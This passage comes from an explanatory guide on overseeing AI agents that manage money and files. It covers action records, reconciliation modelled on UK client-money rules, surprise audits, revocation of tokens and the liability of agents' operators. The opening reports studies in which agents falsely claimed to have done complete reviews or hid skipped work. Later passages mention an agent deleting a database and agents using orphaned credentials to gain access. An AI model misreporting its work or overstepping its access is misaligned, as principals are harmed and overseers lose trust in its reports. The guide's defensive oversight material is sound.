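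The models misreported in different ways. In 100 runs, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review 36 times, and otherwise always disclosed what it had skipped. Grok-4.6 made only 8 false claims, but in 54 runs it did not mention that it had skipped anything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. These jobs involved documents and code, not payments, and several of the models now have newer versions. Still, a principal has little reason to accept "I checked all 60 invoices" without other evidence.

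An agent's honest report can also be wrong. In a test described in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop and received a forged message that the request had succeeded. It stopped without checking the order's status. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent wrote code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the code to the wrong place.

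Independent checks may make false reports rarer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a false-success rate of 3 per cent in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44 to 52 per cent in settings without one, though the settings may also have differed in other ways. It also reports that AI judges treated longer, more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, so having a second model read the agent's log does not replace checking the account itself.

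### What to record

A useful record lets someone who was not there reconstruct an action and compare it with what the principal allowed. The table shows such a record for a payment to a cleaning firm.

| Field | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay approved invoices due this week", with its date and the name of the person who gave it | The principal's own system |
| Agent | The agent's identifier, its model version and the version of its tools | The operator |
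| Permission used | Permission 14, up to $500 per payment, expiring on 31 March | The service that issued the permission |
| Action | $420 to the account ending 3391 for invoice 207, at 10.02 a.m. | The program that forwards the agent's requests |
| Custodian's response | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | The bank |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the exact payment shown | The system that asked for approval |

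*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends separate identifiers for the agent and the user, because a shared login makes it hard to trace which of them acted. The record should also include the model version, which shows whether the operator had changed the model, and the custodian's response, which shows whether an attempted payment went through. Refused requests belong in the record too, since a run of refusals may be the first sign that someone has hijacked the agent.

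*AI Identity* (2026) found that no standard for such records was yet widely adopted. A business with agents from two operators may have to convert the agents' records into one format before it can compare them.

### Who should keep the records

The agent should not be able to change or delete its records. Otherwise, an attacker who takes it over could erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends storage that accepts new entries but no changes, with each entry linked to the one before. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), every signed entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous entry. If somebody alters an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

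Whoever holds the signing key could still rewrite the whole chain. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore recommends that an outside party keep a checkpoint, which is a copy of a recent fingerprint, so that anyone can test the chain against it. Even a perfect chain can't reveal a payment that nobody recorded, so the principal needs a second record that the agent doesn't write to find missing entries.

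A bank statement is a record of this kind. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that other services also sign a receipt for each request they receive from an agent. It compares this with Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE, to which named witnesses added their own seals. The proposal depends on services agreeing to issue receipts, and many have no particular reason to.

A sensible arrangement is for the custodian to keep its own record and for the operator to send each entry immediately to storage that the principal controls. The operator shouldn't hold the only copy, because it and the principal may later dispute what the agent did. A consumer may have no access to the operator's log and have to rely on bank statements and alerts.

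Detailed records create a privacy risk, since a log of every message is as sensitive as the inbox. Agent Trust Infrastructure stores only a fingerprint of each action's details. An auditor who already has an invoice can confirm that it matches the fingerprint, but she can't learn from the fingerprint alone whom the agent paid. The principal therefore also has to keep the full details, with tighter access controls.

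### The UK's rules on client money

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms that hold clients' money to compare their records in two ways, which its *CASS 7.15 Records, accounts and reconciliations* calls internal and external reconciliations.

The firm uses only its own books for the internal reconciliation. Each business day, it uses figures from the close of the previous business day to compare what it should be holding for clients with what its ledgers show in client accounts. If the ledgers show £49,900 against a requirement of £50,000, the firm must find out why and pay £100 into a client account by the close of business that day. It must withdraw any excess by the same deadline.

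For the external reconciliation, the firm must compare its ledgers with the bank's latest statement or confirmation at least once a month. A firm that handles client money every day should usually do this every business day. The firm must investigate any difference and resolve it without undue delay, unless it arises only because the two accounting systems record transactions at different times.

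If the firm can't immediately explain a difference, and one of the records indicates that clients should have more money than is there, the firm must assume that record is right and cover the shortfall with its own money until it settles the matter. This protects clients in the meantime and gives the firm a reason to hurry. The firm must also record the date, steps and result of each reconciliation and keep that record for five years. It must tell the FCA in writing without delay if its books are so inaccurate that it can't meet its record-keeping duties, or if it fails to correct a material difference.

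Similar duties took effect for payment firms on 7 May 2026, in a new chapter called CASS 15. These firms must safeguard customers' money so that customers can get it back if the firm fails. The FCA's *PS25/12* explains that the rules respond to weaknesses in firms' existing practices. The rules cover e-money institutions and most authorised payment institutions, while small payment institutions can opt in. According to The Payments Association's *Navigating the FCA’s new safeguarding rules for payments firms*, firms must carry out internal and external reconciliations at least once every "reconciliation day", which excludes weekends, bank holidays and days when relevant foreign markets are closed.

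The rules exempt firms that only initiate payments from a customer's bank account or display information about it. Most AI agents do much the same, so the rules are more useful to the agents' principals as a pattern than as legal protection. But an operator that holds its customers' balances might need authorisation.

Their timetable also suits people better than software. Suppose a faulty agent with a rolling cap of $1,000 in 24 hours starts making bad payments at 8 p.m. on Friday. Monday's internal reconciliation covers the books only up to Friday's close of business, so it misses those payments. Tuesday's reconciliation is the first to include them, and by 9 a.m. that day the agent could have spent $4,000. If an agent works at weekends, its principal should reconcile then too.

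### Tracing a missing $100

Suppose an agent starts the day with $10,000 in an account and makes authorised payments of $1,840. Nothing comes in, so

expected balance = $10,000 − $1,840 = $8,160.

The bank reports $8,060. To find the missing $100, the business first checks whether its opening balance matched the bank's, because a mismatch would mean the error is older. It then pairs each authorised payment with a line on the bank statement.

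| Payee | Authorised | On the bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Printing firm | $940 | $940 |
| Cleaning firm | $420 | $420 |
| Software company | $380 | $380 |
| Courier | $100 | $100 and $100 |
| Total | $1,840 | $1,940 |

The courier received two payments for one invoice. The action record shows that the agent sent the first payment at 2.04 p.m. but lost its connection before the bank replied. It sent the payment again two minutes later, and the bank carried out both.

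Other causes would have left different traces. A bank charge would appear on the statement with no payee. A payment made with a stolen credential would have no matching entry in the agent's record. A payment still waiting to clear would make the bank's balance too high, not too low.

The business can ask the courier for a refund, but until it arrives only $8,060 is available for other bills. A firm following the CASS rule would put $100 of its own money into the client's account in the meantime, and an operator could promise to do the same for its customers. Whether to suspend the agent depends on the cause of the fault. The amount is a poor guide to how serious the fault is, because an agent that retries without checking could just as easily have paid the printing firm twice.

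Comparing balances alone can hide errors that cancel out. If an unexpected $100 refund had arrived the same afternoon, the bank's balance would have been exactly $8,160. Only someone who compared the individual transactions would have seen the duplicate payment.

### What reconciliation misses

Reconciling the agent's records with the bank's doesn't show whether an authorized payment was foolish. Suppose the $380 was wasted on renewing a design program for an employee who left in May. The agent still followed its instructions, stayed within its permission and paid the right company, and the bank recorded the same amount, so both records are correct.

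A fraudulent payment can reconcile too. If a thief has used a forged letter to get their account number onto the supplier list, the business's records and the bank's will both show a payment to that account. To discover the fraud, somebody has to call the supplier or wait for it to complain.

Reconciliation shows whether the assets are in their recorded locations. Judging whether a payment was worthwhile requires reading the invoice and knowing something about the business. A person can do that for a sample of payments even if there are too many to review them all.

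### Files, permissions and messages

The same method works for assets other than money if the principal can obtain two independent records. For files, the calculation is

expected files = files at the start + authorised additions − authorised deletions.

If an agent starts with 4,200 files, adds 35 and deletes 12, it should end with 4,223. But the count could be right even if the agent had overwritten a signed contract with a draft, so the business should compare each file's fingerprint as well as the total. A bank balance doesn't have this problem because dollars are interchangeable.

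| Asset | What the principal expects | Independent record | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The opening list plus authorised changes | The storage company's list, with fingerprints | Copies the agent has sent elsewhere |
| Permissions | The principal's list of permissions granted | The active credentials shown by each service | Credentials at a service nobody thought to check |
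| Messages | Messages the principal authorised | The mail provider's delivery log | A tactless message to an approved recipient |

The most important gap in these checks is copying. Unlike stealing money, which lowers the balance, sending a stranger the customer database leaves the original in place, so comparing the files at the start and end of the day would show no loss. To detect the copying, the business would need the storage company's log of who opened or downloaded each file. Even then, checking the log might come too late, since the disclosure can't be undone.

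In a teaching example from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this checkable, Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each email must be covered by a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand and that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The auditor has the agent's log, a log of approved permissions from a separate server, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

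For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment. For another, sent to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. To prove the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in March. If part of the server's log is missing, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the claim is true. Even complete records can't show whether the person who approved an email understood it.

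### Surprise examinations

The SEC's custody rule generally requires an annual surprise examination by an independent public accountant, who chooses the date without telling the adviser and varies it from year to year. The accountant verifies that the clients' funds and securities exist, including those held by an outside custodian, and compares them with the adviser's records. Under the SEC (2010) release that introduced the current requirement, the accountant must report any material discrepancy to the SEC within one business day.

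Because the accountant arrives unannounced, a dishonest adviser can't borrow money to refill an account just before the visit and withdraw it the next day.

In 2003 the SEC waived the examination for advisers whose clients received statements directly from the custodian at least quarterly. It reasoned that clients could spot a suspicious withdrawal on a statement and act sooner than an annual examination would allow. The change also saved advisers the accountant's fee.

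The SEC reversed this in 2009 for many advisers after bringing a series of fraud cases. In one settled case, it alleged that an adviser had taken more than $400,000 from a client's account over nearly a year and falsified the client's statements, even though an independent custodian held the assets. The SEC concluded that an accountant would provide "another set of eyes" and find problems that clients might not.

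The SEC received more than 1,300 comment letters on the proposal, about 1,100 of them form letters or close copies from smaller firms. Many critics argued that the examination would add little when an independent custodian already sent statements to clients, and that its cost could drive small advisers out of business. The SEC partly agreed and exempted advisers who had custody only because they could deduct their own fees, since the examination verifies assets, not fees. Clients can check the fee on the custodian's statement.

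A principal who delegated the bills to an agent to avoid paperwork may not read the statements. If the agent also manages the inbox, it may file a statement before anyone sees it. Public records can sometimes help. Bureaucracy Times reports that under the SEC's 2026 crypto proposal, advisers who hold clients' keys would send quarterly statements giving each client's blockchain address and encouraging the client to check the balance there.

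Surprise matters less when examining an agent's bank account, because the bank's full history would show any money that left and came back. It is more useful for things that leave less history, such as the agent's current instructions and memory. An operator who knew the date could also run a better model that day. A small business could ask its usual accountant to pick one day each quarter, get the balances and active permissions directly from the services, and read the full records of a few payments.

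### Compulsory leave and a fresh agent

Many banks make employees in sensitive jobs take at least two consecutive weeks off each year. The US Federal Reserve recommended this in 1996 guidance, reasoning that most embezzlement requires the embezzler's continual presence. For example, a clerk who steals one customer's deposit may have to keep covering the gap with later customers' deposits. Someone else who does the job for two weeks is likely to find the gap, whereas scattered days off would let the clerk catch up between them. The guidance also recommended cutting off remote access, since a clerk who can log in could keep hiding the theft while away.

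A principal could temporarily replace an agent, as an employer might when an employee is on holiday. The procedure below is a proposal, and its value is untested.

1. Choose a date without telling the agent, and suspend all its credentials and scheduled tasks. Preserve its memory as evidence.
2. Start a fresh instance with the written policies, the verified supplier list and the custodian's records, but none of the first agent's accumulated memory.
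3. Have the fresh agent calculate the expected balances and list the bills due, using read-only access. It should not be able to contact the first agent.
4. Let it handle routine work for long enough to cover a full billing cycle, with a person approving each payment.
5. Compare its results with the first agent's records, and have a person investigate every difference before the first agent returns.

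Comparing the old agent with a fresh one could reveal false information that someone planted in the old agent's memory. For example, if the old agent pays a supplier using an account number that appears only in its own notes, the fresh agent will use the number on the verified list instead. The comparison could also reveal that the old agent relies on legitimate information recorded only in its memory, such as a landlord's agreement to accept rent on the fifth. In that case the fresh agent would be wrong, so a person has to judge the differences.

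Vaid's programming experiments give some indirect support for starting without the old memory, but they didn't test this procedure.

The comparison with bank staff is weakest when the fault lies in the model. A substitute clerk has a different mind from the clerk on leave, but two instances of the same model may both misread the same European invoice. Using a different model would help somewhat. An agent's mistakes may also stay hidden without its continual presence, so its absence won't necessarily reveal them.

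### Comparing the methods

In continuous monitoring, software examines each action as it happens and raises an alarm or stops the action when something looks wrong. The table compares continuous monitoring with reconciliation and inspecting a random sample.

| | Continuous monitoring | Daily reconciliation | Random inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a problem | Seconds or minutes, if the monitor recognises it | Usually a day, longer if nobody checks at weekends | Weeks or months |
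| Main cost | Running the monitor and answering false alarms | Connecting the records and explaining differences | A knowledgeable person's time |
| Privacy | The monitor may see every message and document | Mostly amounts, payees and file names | Full details, but only for the sample |
| What it misses | Harm it doesn't recognise, and actions that bypass it | Foolish authorised acts, copied information and errors in both records | Problems outside the sample |

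The chance that a sample catches a problem is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent makes 60 payments a month and 3 of them are foolish. If the owner reads 10 at random, the chance of seeing at least one foolish payment is

1 − (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 43%.

Reading 20 raises it to 71 per cent. If the owner reads 10 every month and the agent keeps making foolish payments at the same rate, the chance reaches 81 per cent after three months. Three months is acceptable for catching unnecessary software renewals but far too slow for catching a hijacked agent that can empty the account overnight.

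A small business could monitor continuously for a few events, such as a new payee, a new credential or a large download. It could also reconcile the account automatically every day and have the owner check a sample of ten payments a month. The sample should include some small payments, because the owner will probably have looked at the large ones when approving them.

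## Reviewing, suspending and withdrawing authority

Even an agent with a clean record needs regular review, because the record covers only past conduct. Banking rules set a schedule for such reviews. The eCFR's *Exercising Fiduciary Powers* (12 CFR 150.200 to 150.220) requires a US federal savings association that manages other people's property to review each account before accepting it, to decide whether it can administer the account properly. If the association has discretion over the investments, it must review all the assets promptly after accepting the account. It must review them again at least once every calendar year to judge whether they suit the account, individually and together.

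A principal can copy the first two reviews almost directly. Before granting authority, the principal decides whether the agent can do the job. About a week later, the principal checks which permissions the services actually recorded and reads the agent's first transactions. Later reviews need a more flexible timetable. The same rules let an association replace its annual audit with separate audits of each activity, at intervals that suit that activity's nature and risk. Under that approach, an agent that renews one web address a year might need only a yearly review, while one that pays suppliers every day might need a monthly one.

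The bank's yearly review mainly covers the assets, because the institution managing them usually changes slowly. An agent can change suddenly, so the principal has to review the agent as well as the account. If the operator replaces the model in June, a different system makes every decision from then on, but the bank statement can still show the same $20,000 balance and payments to the same suppliers.

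### Changes that call for a new review

| Change | Why it matters | What to do before the agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It may handle the same invoice differently | Repeat the stored tests, then restart with a lower cap |
| Instructions | New wording may conflict with an old rule | Test the cases that the new wording affects |
| Tools | A new tool may add to what existing permissions allow | Work out again what all the permissions allow together |
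| Memory | A reset can lose facts, and an import can bring in false ones | Compare saved payment details with the verified list |
| Operator | Its staff, security and terms may all be different | Treat the agent as new and issue new credentials |
| Size of the assets | Larger sums raise exposure and may bring unfamiliar cases | Recalculate exposure and add high-value tests |

Giving an agent a new tool can cause problems that are hard to see in a list of permissions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent combines from several sources, and whether its user is entitled to see the result. For example, an agent that can read staff calendars might work out who is having medical treatment once it also has access to expense claims, although neither source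 records this.

A reset, a bulk import or a change to a supplier's bank details is a better trigger for reviewing the agent than each new note. The agent's memory changes daily, so a review after every note would be impractical.

Model changes are harder to manage because they can be frequent and the principal may not hear of them. If the operator changed models twice a year, repeating a seven-month staged trial after each change would keep the agent on trial permanently. A business could instead keep its test invoices, run them all through the new model before giving it access to the account, and then allow 60 payments under a reduced cap. The reduced cap matters because this process provides weaker evidence than the full trial.

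The business also needs to know when the model changes, and it can require notice in its contract with the operator. If a separate service issues the agent's short-lived task permissions, that service could refuse to issue one when the model version differs from the one approved. This check works only if the operator reports the version honestly. Consumers can rarely negotiate such contract terms, which is a reason to keep their agents' caps low.

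### The order of action after a suspected fault

Suppose a bookkeeper notices at 10.05 a.m. that the agent has paid a supplier nobody recognises. She doesn't yet know whether the agent made a mistake or someone hijacked it, but she can begin the same way in either case.

1. Stop new acts. Freeze the agent's access at the bank, the card company and any credential service. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because it may misunderstand or be under someone else's control.
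2. End its credentials. Revoke every token, key and login on the permissions list, including any the agent created.
3. Stop other agents to which it passed authority. They may have credentials of their own that still work.
4. Deal with pending payments. Cancel suspicious ones where the bank allows it, and pass the legitimate ones to a person.
5. Preserve the records. Copy the agent's memory, instructions, model version and logs before anyone resets or repairs it.
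6. Reconcile the accounts, files and permissions, going back to before the first suspicious act.
7. Decide whether to restore access. Find the cause, correct it, repeat the relevant tests and start with less authority than before.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, gives similar advice. It is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. It recommends building ways to rapidly block or terminate an agent, and verifying and strengthening containment before letting the agent resume. It also covers near misses, which here would include a bad payment that the bank happened to refuse.

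The agencies list collecting evidence before shutting the agent down. One argument for waiting comes from Security Magazine's summary of an earlier government advisory on cyberattacks, which reports that acting too early can alert intruders and lead them to change tactics. A large security team might gain something by watching an intruder for a day, but a small business with money leaving its account probably wouldn't, and freezing access at the bank doesn't erase the agent's memory. The advisory also gives two warnings that apply well to agents. Resetting one password may not solve the problem, because an intruder probably has several credentials, and organisations often fail to keep important logs, which they should retain for at least a year.

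### Why revocation can take time

Some services accept a token until it expires, even after the principal has revoked it, because they check only its digital signature and expiry time. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for research networks, points out that the internet standard for revoking tokens doesn't necessarily work for signed tokens, because a service can verify them "offline".

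Suppose a bank accepts an agent's token for one hour without checking whether anyone has revoked it, and caps the agent's spending at $1,000 in any 60 minutes. The agent gets a token at 10.00 a.m. A thief copies it, and the owner revokes it at 10.05, before any money has gone. The bank will still accept the token until 11.00, so

remaining exposure = hourly cap × token lifetime = $1,000 × 1 = $1,000.

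If the cap reset on the hour, a token valid across the reset could allow twice as much. Even with the rolling cap, a 24-hour token revoked in its first few minutes could still allow up to $24,000 in payments. Cutting the lifetime to five minutes would give the thief less time, but they could still take the whole $1,000 in a single payment.

A live check, in which the bank asks the token's issuer about each payment, removes most of this exposure, but the bank can't approve any payments when it can't reach the issuer. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, regards real-time revocation as the ideal and advises organisations without it to choose token lifetimes carefully. The bookkeeper can also avoid the delay by freezing the agent's access at the bank, which is why that step comes first.

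Copied tokens cause a second kind of delay. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that anyone who finds an ordinary token can use it. One remedy is to tie each token to the agent's private key, as AP2 does with mandates, so that a copy is useless without that key.

Instructions the agent has already given may also take effect after its access ends. A bank will carry out a payment scheduled for Friday even if the agent lost its login on Wednesday. A hijacker might have made the agent create a rule that forwards the principal's mail to an outside address, and revoking the agent's token won't delete the rule. Someone has to check the scheduled payments, mail rules and automatic tasks at each service.

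### Withdrawing tokens, cards and blockchain permissions

OAuth is the standard behind many buttons that connect one service to another. The service's authorisation server typically gives the agent a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens. The principal can usually disconnect the agent in the service's settings. The server must then cancel the refresh token, or the agent will get a new access token every hour, each allowing another $1,000 of spending. The system that holds the asset must also stop accepting the current access token. Deleting the agent from the operator's app may leave both tokens working.

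An agent with 30 connections may have tokens from 30 servers. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposed a standard way for a company's security software to ask an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. This would be quick, but a person who shares her account with an agent would have to sign in again too, and each service would have to support the standard. The February draft was due to expire in August unless renewed.

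A cardholder can usually freeze or cancel a card through its issuer, which then refuses new payments. A shop may still collect a payment approved before the freeze. Card networks can also give shops the number of a replacement card so that subscriptions continue, so the principal should contact the shop to cancel any subscription the agent started.

Nobody can revoke the key to an ordinary blockchain account. If the agent had that key, the owner has to move the assets to a new account before a thief does. The owner of a programmable account can use the master key to remove the agent's key, but must wait for the network to process the change, and the agent's pending transactions may go through first. Removing the key also doesn't cancel approvals the account gave to other programs, such as permission for a trading program to take up to 10,000 tokens, so the owner must cancel those separately.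 If the key is split among several signers, the others have to replace the agent's share.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is still working out how organisations should handle these problems. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and name SCIM, an existing standard, as a possible way to revoke an agent's identity across several systems. SCIM manages accounts but doesn't itself determine what an agent may do.

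The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of them and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples but has not yet published it. The first phase covers agents within businesses, so households may wait some time for similar guidance.

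More general advice on tokens is further along. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced the final version of its guidelines on protecting them. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. They are for government agencies and cloud providers, but a business can ask its cloud provider whether it follows them.

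### The harm of stopping

Stopping an agent can itself cause losses. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out before an incident what they can isolate without breaking the systems they depend on, and what they would lose by doing nothing.

Suppose that suspending an agent would delay a bill and incur a $35 late fee, while leaving it running for another hour would put $1,000 at risk. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a hijacker controls the agent and would take the full amount, waiting has an expected cost of $100. Suspending the agent is cheaper whenever that chance is above 3.5 per cent. Suspension could cost more if the bill is an insurance premium and the house could lose its cover, but a person can often suspend the agent and pay the bill by hand.

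The principal should define a safe state for each task in advance, one in which the work can wait without causing serious harm.

| Task | Danger if the agent stops midway | Safe state | What the replacement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying bills | A policy or service lapses | Standing orders continue and all other payments wait | A list of due dates and a separate bank login |
| Trading | A holding has no protection against a fall in price | No new trades, unfilled purchases cancelled, protective sell orders left in place | Authority to trade and a list of open positions |
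| Moving a database | Some records are in the old system and some in the new | The old system stays in use until the new copy is complete and checked | A log of completed steps and instructions for undoing them |
| Answering customers | Urgent messages go unread | An automatic reply gives a phone number | Access to the inbox and recent conversations |

Selling everything is rarely a safe way to suspend a trading agent, because a forced sale could cost more than the original fault. Leaving everything alone can be just as bad if the agent was about to place an order to limit its losses. The agent should therefore trade only when someone who understands its positions is available.

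A replacement agent can take over faster than a person, but it should have its own credentials, which stay inactive until needed. If the fault may lie in the model, a different model or a person should take over. The person's access must not depend on the agent. For example, an owner whose bank sends password resets to the inbox the agent manages could be locked out of her account when she needs to take over. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills. A small business could hold one by suspending its agent for a morning and checking whether someone can pay that day's bills.

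The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from six government cybersecurity agencies, advises organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and, in a passage quoted by TinyFish, to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Keeping the old database for an extra month means paying for storage, and keeping a person on call means paying wages, so a principal might reserve these precautions for tasks that would be hard to undo.

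### Backups the agent cannot delete

The Replit deletion shows why backups need a credential that the agent can't access. Some storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents anyone, even an agent that has obtained an administrator's login, from deleting or changing a copy for a set period.

Backups have to be kept for longer than it takes to notice a fault. Suppose an agent starts corrupting customer addresses on the 1st, the business keeps daily backups for seven days, and a customer complains on the 12th. Every remaining backup contains corrupted addresses. With 30 days of backups, the business could restore the last good copy, though it would have to re-enter or recover eleven days of genuine changes. It should also practise restoring a copy before it needs one, to check that its backups work.

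### Retiring an agent

Retiring an agent means revoking its authority at every service, even if nothing has gone wrong. NIST warns that agents may find "orphaned credentials", which no longer have an active owner, and use them to gain more access. A retired agent's successor could therefore find and use a key that nobody remembered to revoke.

The principal can work through the permissions list, revoke each credential, and confirm that it no longer works. Any remaining money should go back to the principal, and someone should take over unfinished orders, subscriptions and disputes. If the agent has its own email address, that should be among the last things to close, because suppliers may still be sending invoices there and the principal may need it to recover accounts the agent opened with it.

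Under the eCFR rules, a savings association must document the opening and closing of each account it manages for others and keep its records for three years after the account closes or any related litigation ends, whichever is later. A principal could keep the final reconciliation, the list of revoked permissions and the agent's action records for a similar period. The agent's full memory is harder to decide on, because it may help explain an old payment but may also contain years of private messages. The principal could keep an encrypted copy until the period for disputing payments has passed, then delete it and ask the operator to delete its copy too.

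## Deciding who bears a loss

After a principal shuts down a faulty agent, somebody still has to bear the loss it caused. Custody rules work partly because they apply to people and firms with something to lose. An investment adviser who steals from clients can lose her licence and her savings and go to prison. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software can't. An AI agent legally owns nothing, so the duty to pay has to fall on its operator, the developer of its model, its principal or another party, such as a bank.

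In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for giving a passenger wrong advice about a discounted fare. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the passenger. That case was fairly simple because the chatbot worked for the airline and misled a customer. Deciding who pays is harder when an agent harms the person it works for.

### What a human agent owes

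Agency law governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and company buyers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of this law that US courts often follow, includes four duties that matter here.

| Duty | What a human agent must do | What an AI agent might do to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit and take no secret profit | Choose a printer on its merits, even if another seller pays the operator |
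| Care | Work with normal competence and diligence | Check the dates before booking a flight |
| Obedience to authority | Follow lawful instructions and stay within the authority given | Pay only the suppliers the principal has approved |
| Separate accounting | Keep the principal's property apart and account for what comes in and goes out | Keep money out of the operator's own accounts and record each payment |

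Riedl and Desai illustrate authority with an agent who may spend up to $100 to send a document overnight and hasn't been told which courier to use. If she pays $95 for a courier she considers more reliable than the $75 postal service, she has probably acted within her implied authority, which covers what she reasonably understands the task to require. If she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself. Her duty of loyalty applies even when she stays within the budget. If her principal gives her $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and she finds them for $9,000, she can't keep the remaining $1,000.

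An AI agent that overspends has no money to repay the $50. The *Restatement* also treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. On that view, the user has bought a delivery with a faulty tool, and any claim against the operator has to rest on something else, such as the contract between them.

### Whether the same duties should apply to AI

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law mainly to identify problems. An agent may know things its principal doesn't, exercise discretion badly, serve someone else's interests or pass work to other agents. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

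In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to software. They would instead use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and have engineers design the software accordingly. For example, the interface through which an agent sends orders to a shop can refuse an order the agent has no authority to place. They consider such controls arguably stronger than the law's ways of disciplining people. They also want developers to train models to be loyal.

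The argument is strongest on preventing losses, since blocking a payment is better than suing over it later. But an interface that enforces a $5,000 limit can't compensate a family whose agent spends that $5,000 badly.

Others want binding duties. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that conversational agents that act like advisers should meet the fiduciary standard that requires doctors and lawyers to put their clients' interests first. Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by saying that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the agent.

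The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would turn similar duties into law. It would let people appoint "custodial user agents" to act for them on large online platforms. His office's summary of the draft, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), calls for "fiduciary-like" conduct from any agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards.

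According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules. Their agents would have to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing, keep auditable records and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users could not waive these duties. But the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. It was still in committee when the firm wrote.

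### A public register of agents

A person seeking compensation first has to find out whose agent caused the loss. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant brings in many other agents from several companies, and one of them connects his house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

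One proposal is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own but AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which could be traced to identifiable owners.

A public register would also list what each agent may do. An entry might allow an agent to commit its A-corp to at most $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A supplier's computer could check the entry almost instantly before accepting an order. Today a supplier dealing with a company's employee may have to guess at limits that exist only in internal documents.

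Arbel and colleagues think registration should eventually be compulsory, with penalties for businesses that fail to check. Voluntary registration would not help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who never chose to deal with the AI, and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they were dealing with. A lighter requirement could start with high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

The register would make agents easier to trace, but compensation would still depend on the A-corp having money. If its owner puts in $500 and the A-corp causes a $5,000 loss, the victim may recover only $500. Arbel and colleagues say owners could also be responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but when they couldn't, the victim could still be left with a shortfall. A minimum capital or insurance requirement would reduce it. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AIs running the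 A-corp to protect its money because they need it to pursue their own goals, but that is a prediction about future systems' behavior.

### A holiday on the wrong weekend

In an example from Wagman, a family asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment was authorised, and every seller supplied exactly what the agent ordered. The family has four possible ways to get its money back.

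The first is to cancel with the sellers. Most US states recognise contracts made by software, even if no person reviewed them, so the airline can probably hold the family to the booking. But for flights booked at least a week ahead, airlines in the US generally have to allow free cancellation for 24 hours or hold the fare for that long without payment. A family that reads the confirmation the same evening may still be able to cancel.

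Disputing the card charge is less promising, because card disputes mainly cover charges the customer didn't authorise and purchases that never arrived or weren't as described. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet preserve these protections and leave delivery and returns to the shops. Neither provision helps a customer whose agent chose a trip badly.

The family could also claim against the operator under its terms of service. Software companies often cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous year. For a subscriber who pays $20 a month, the cap would be $240.

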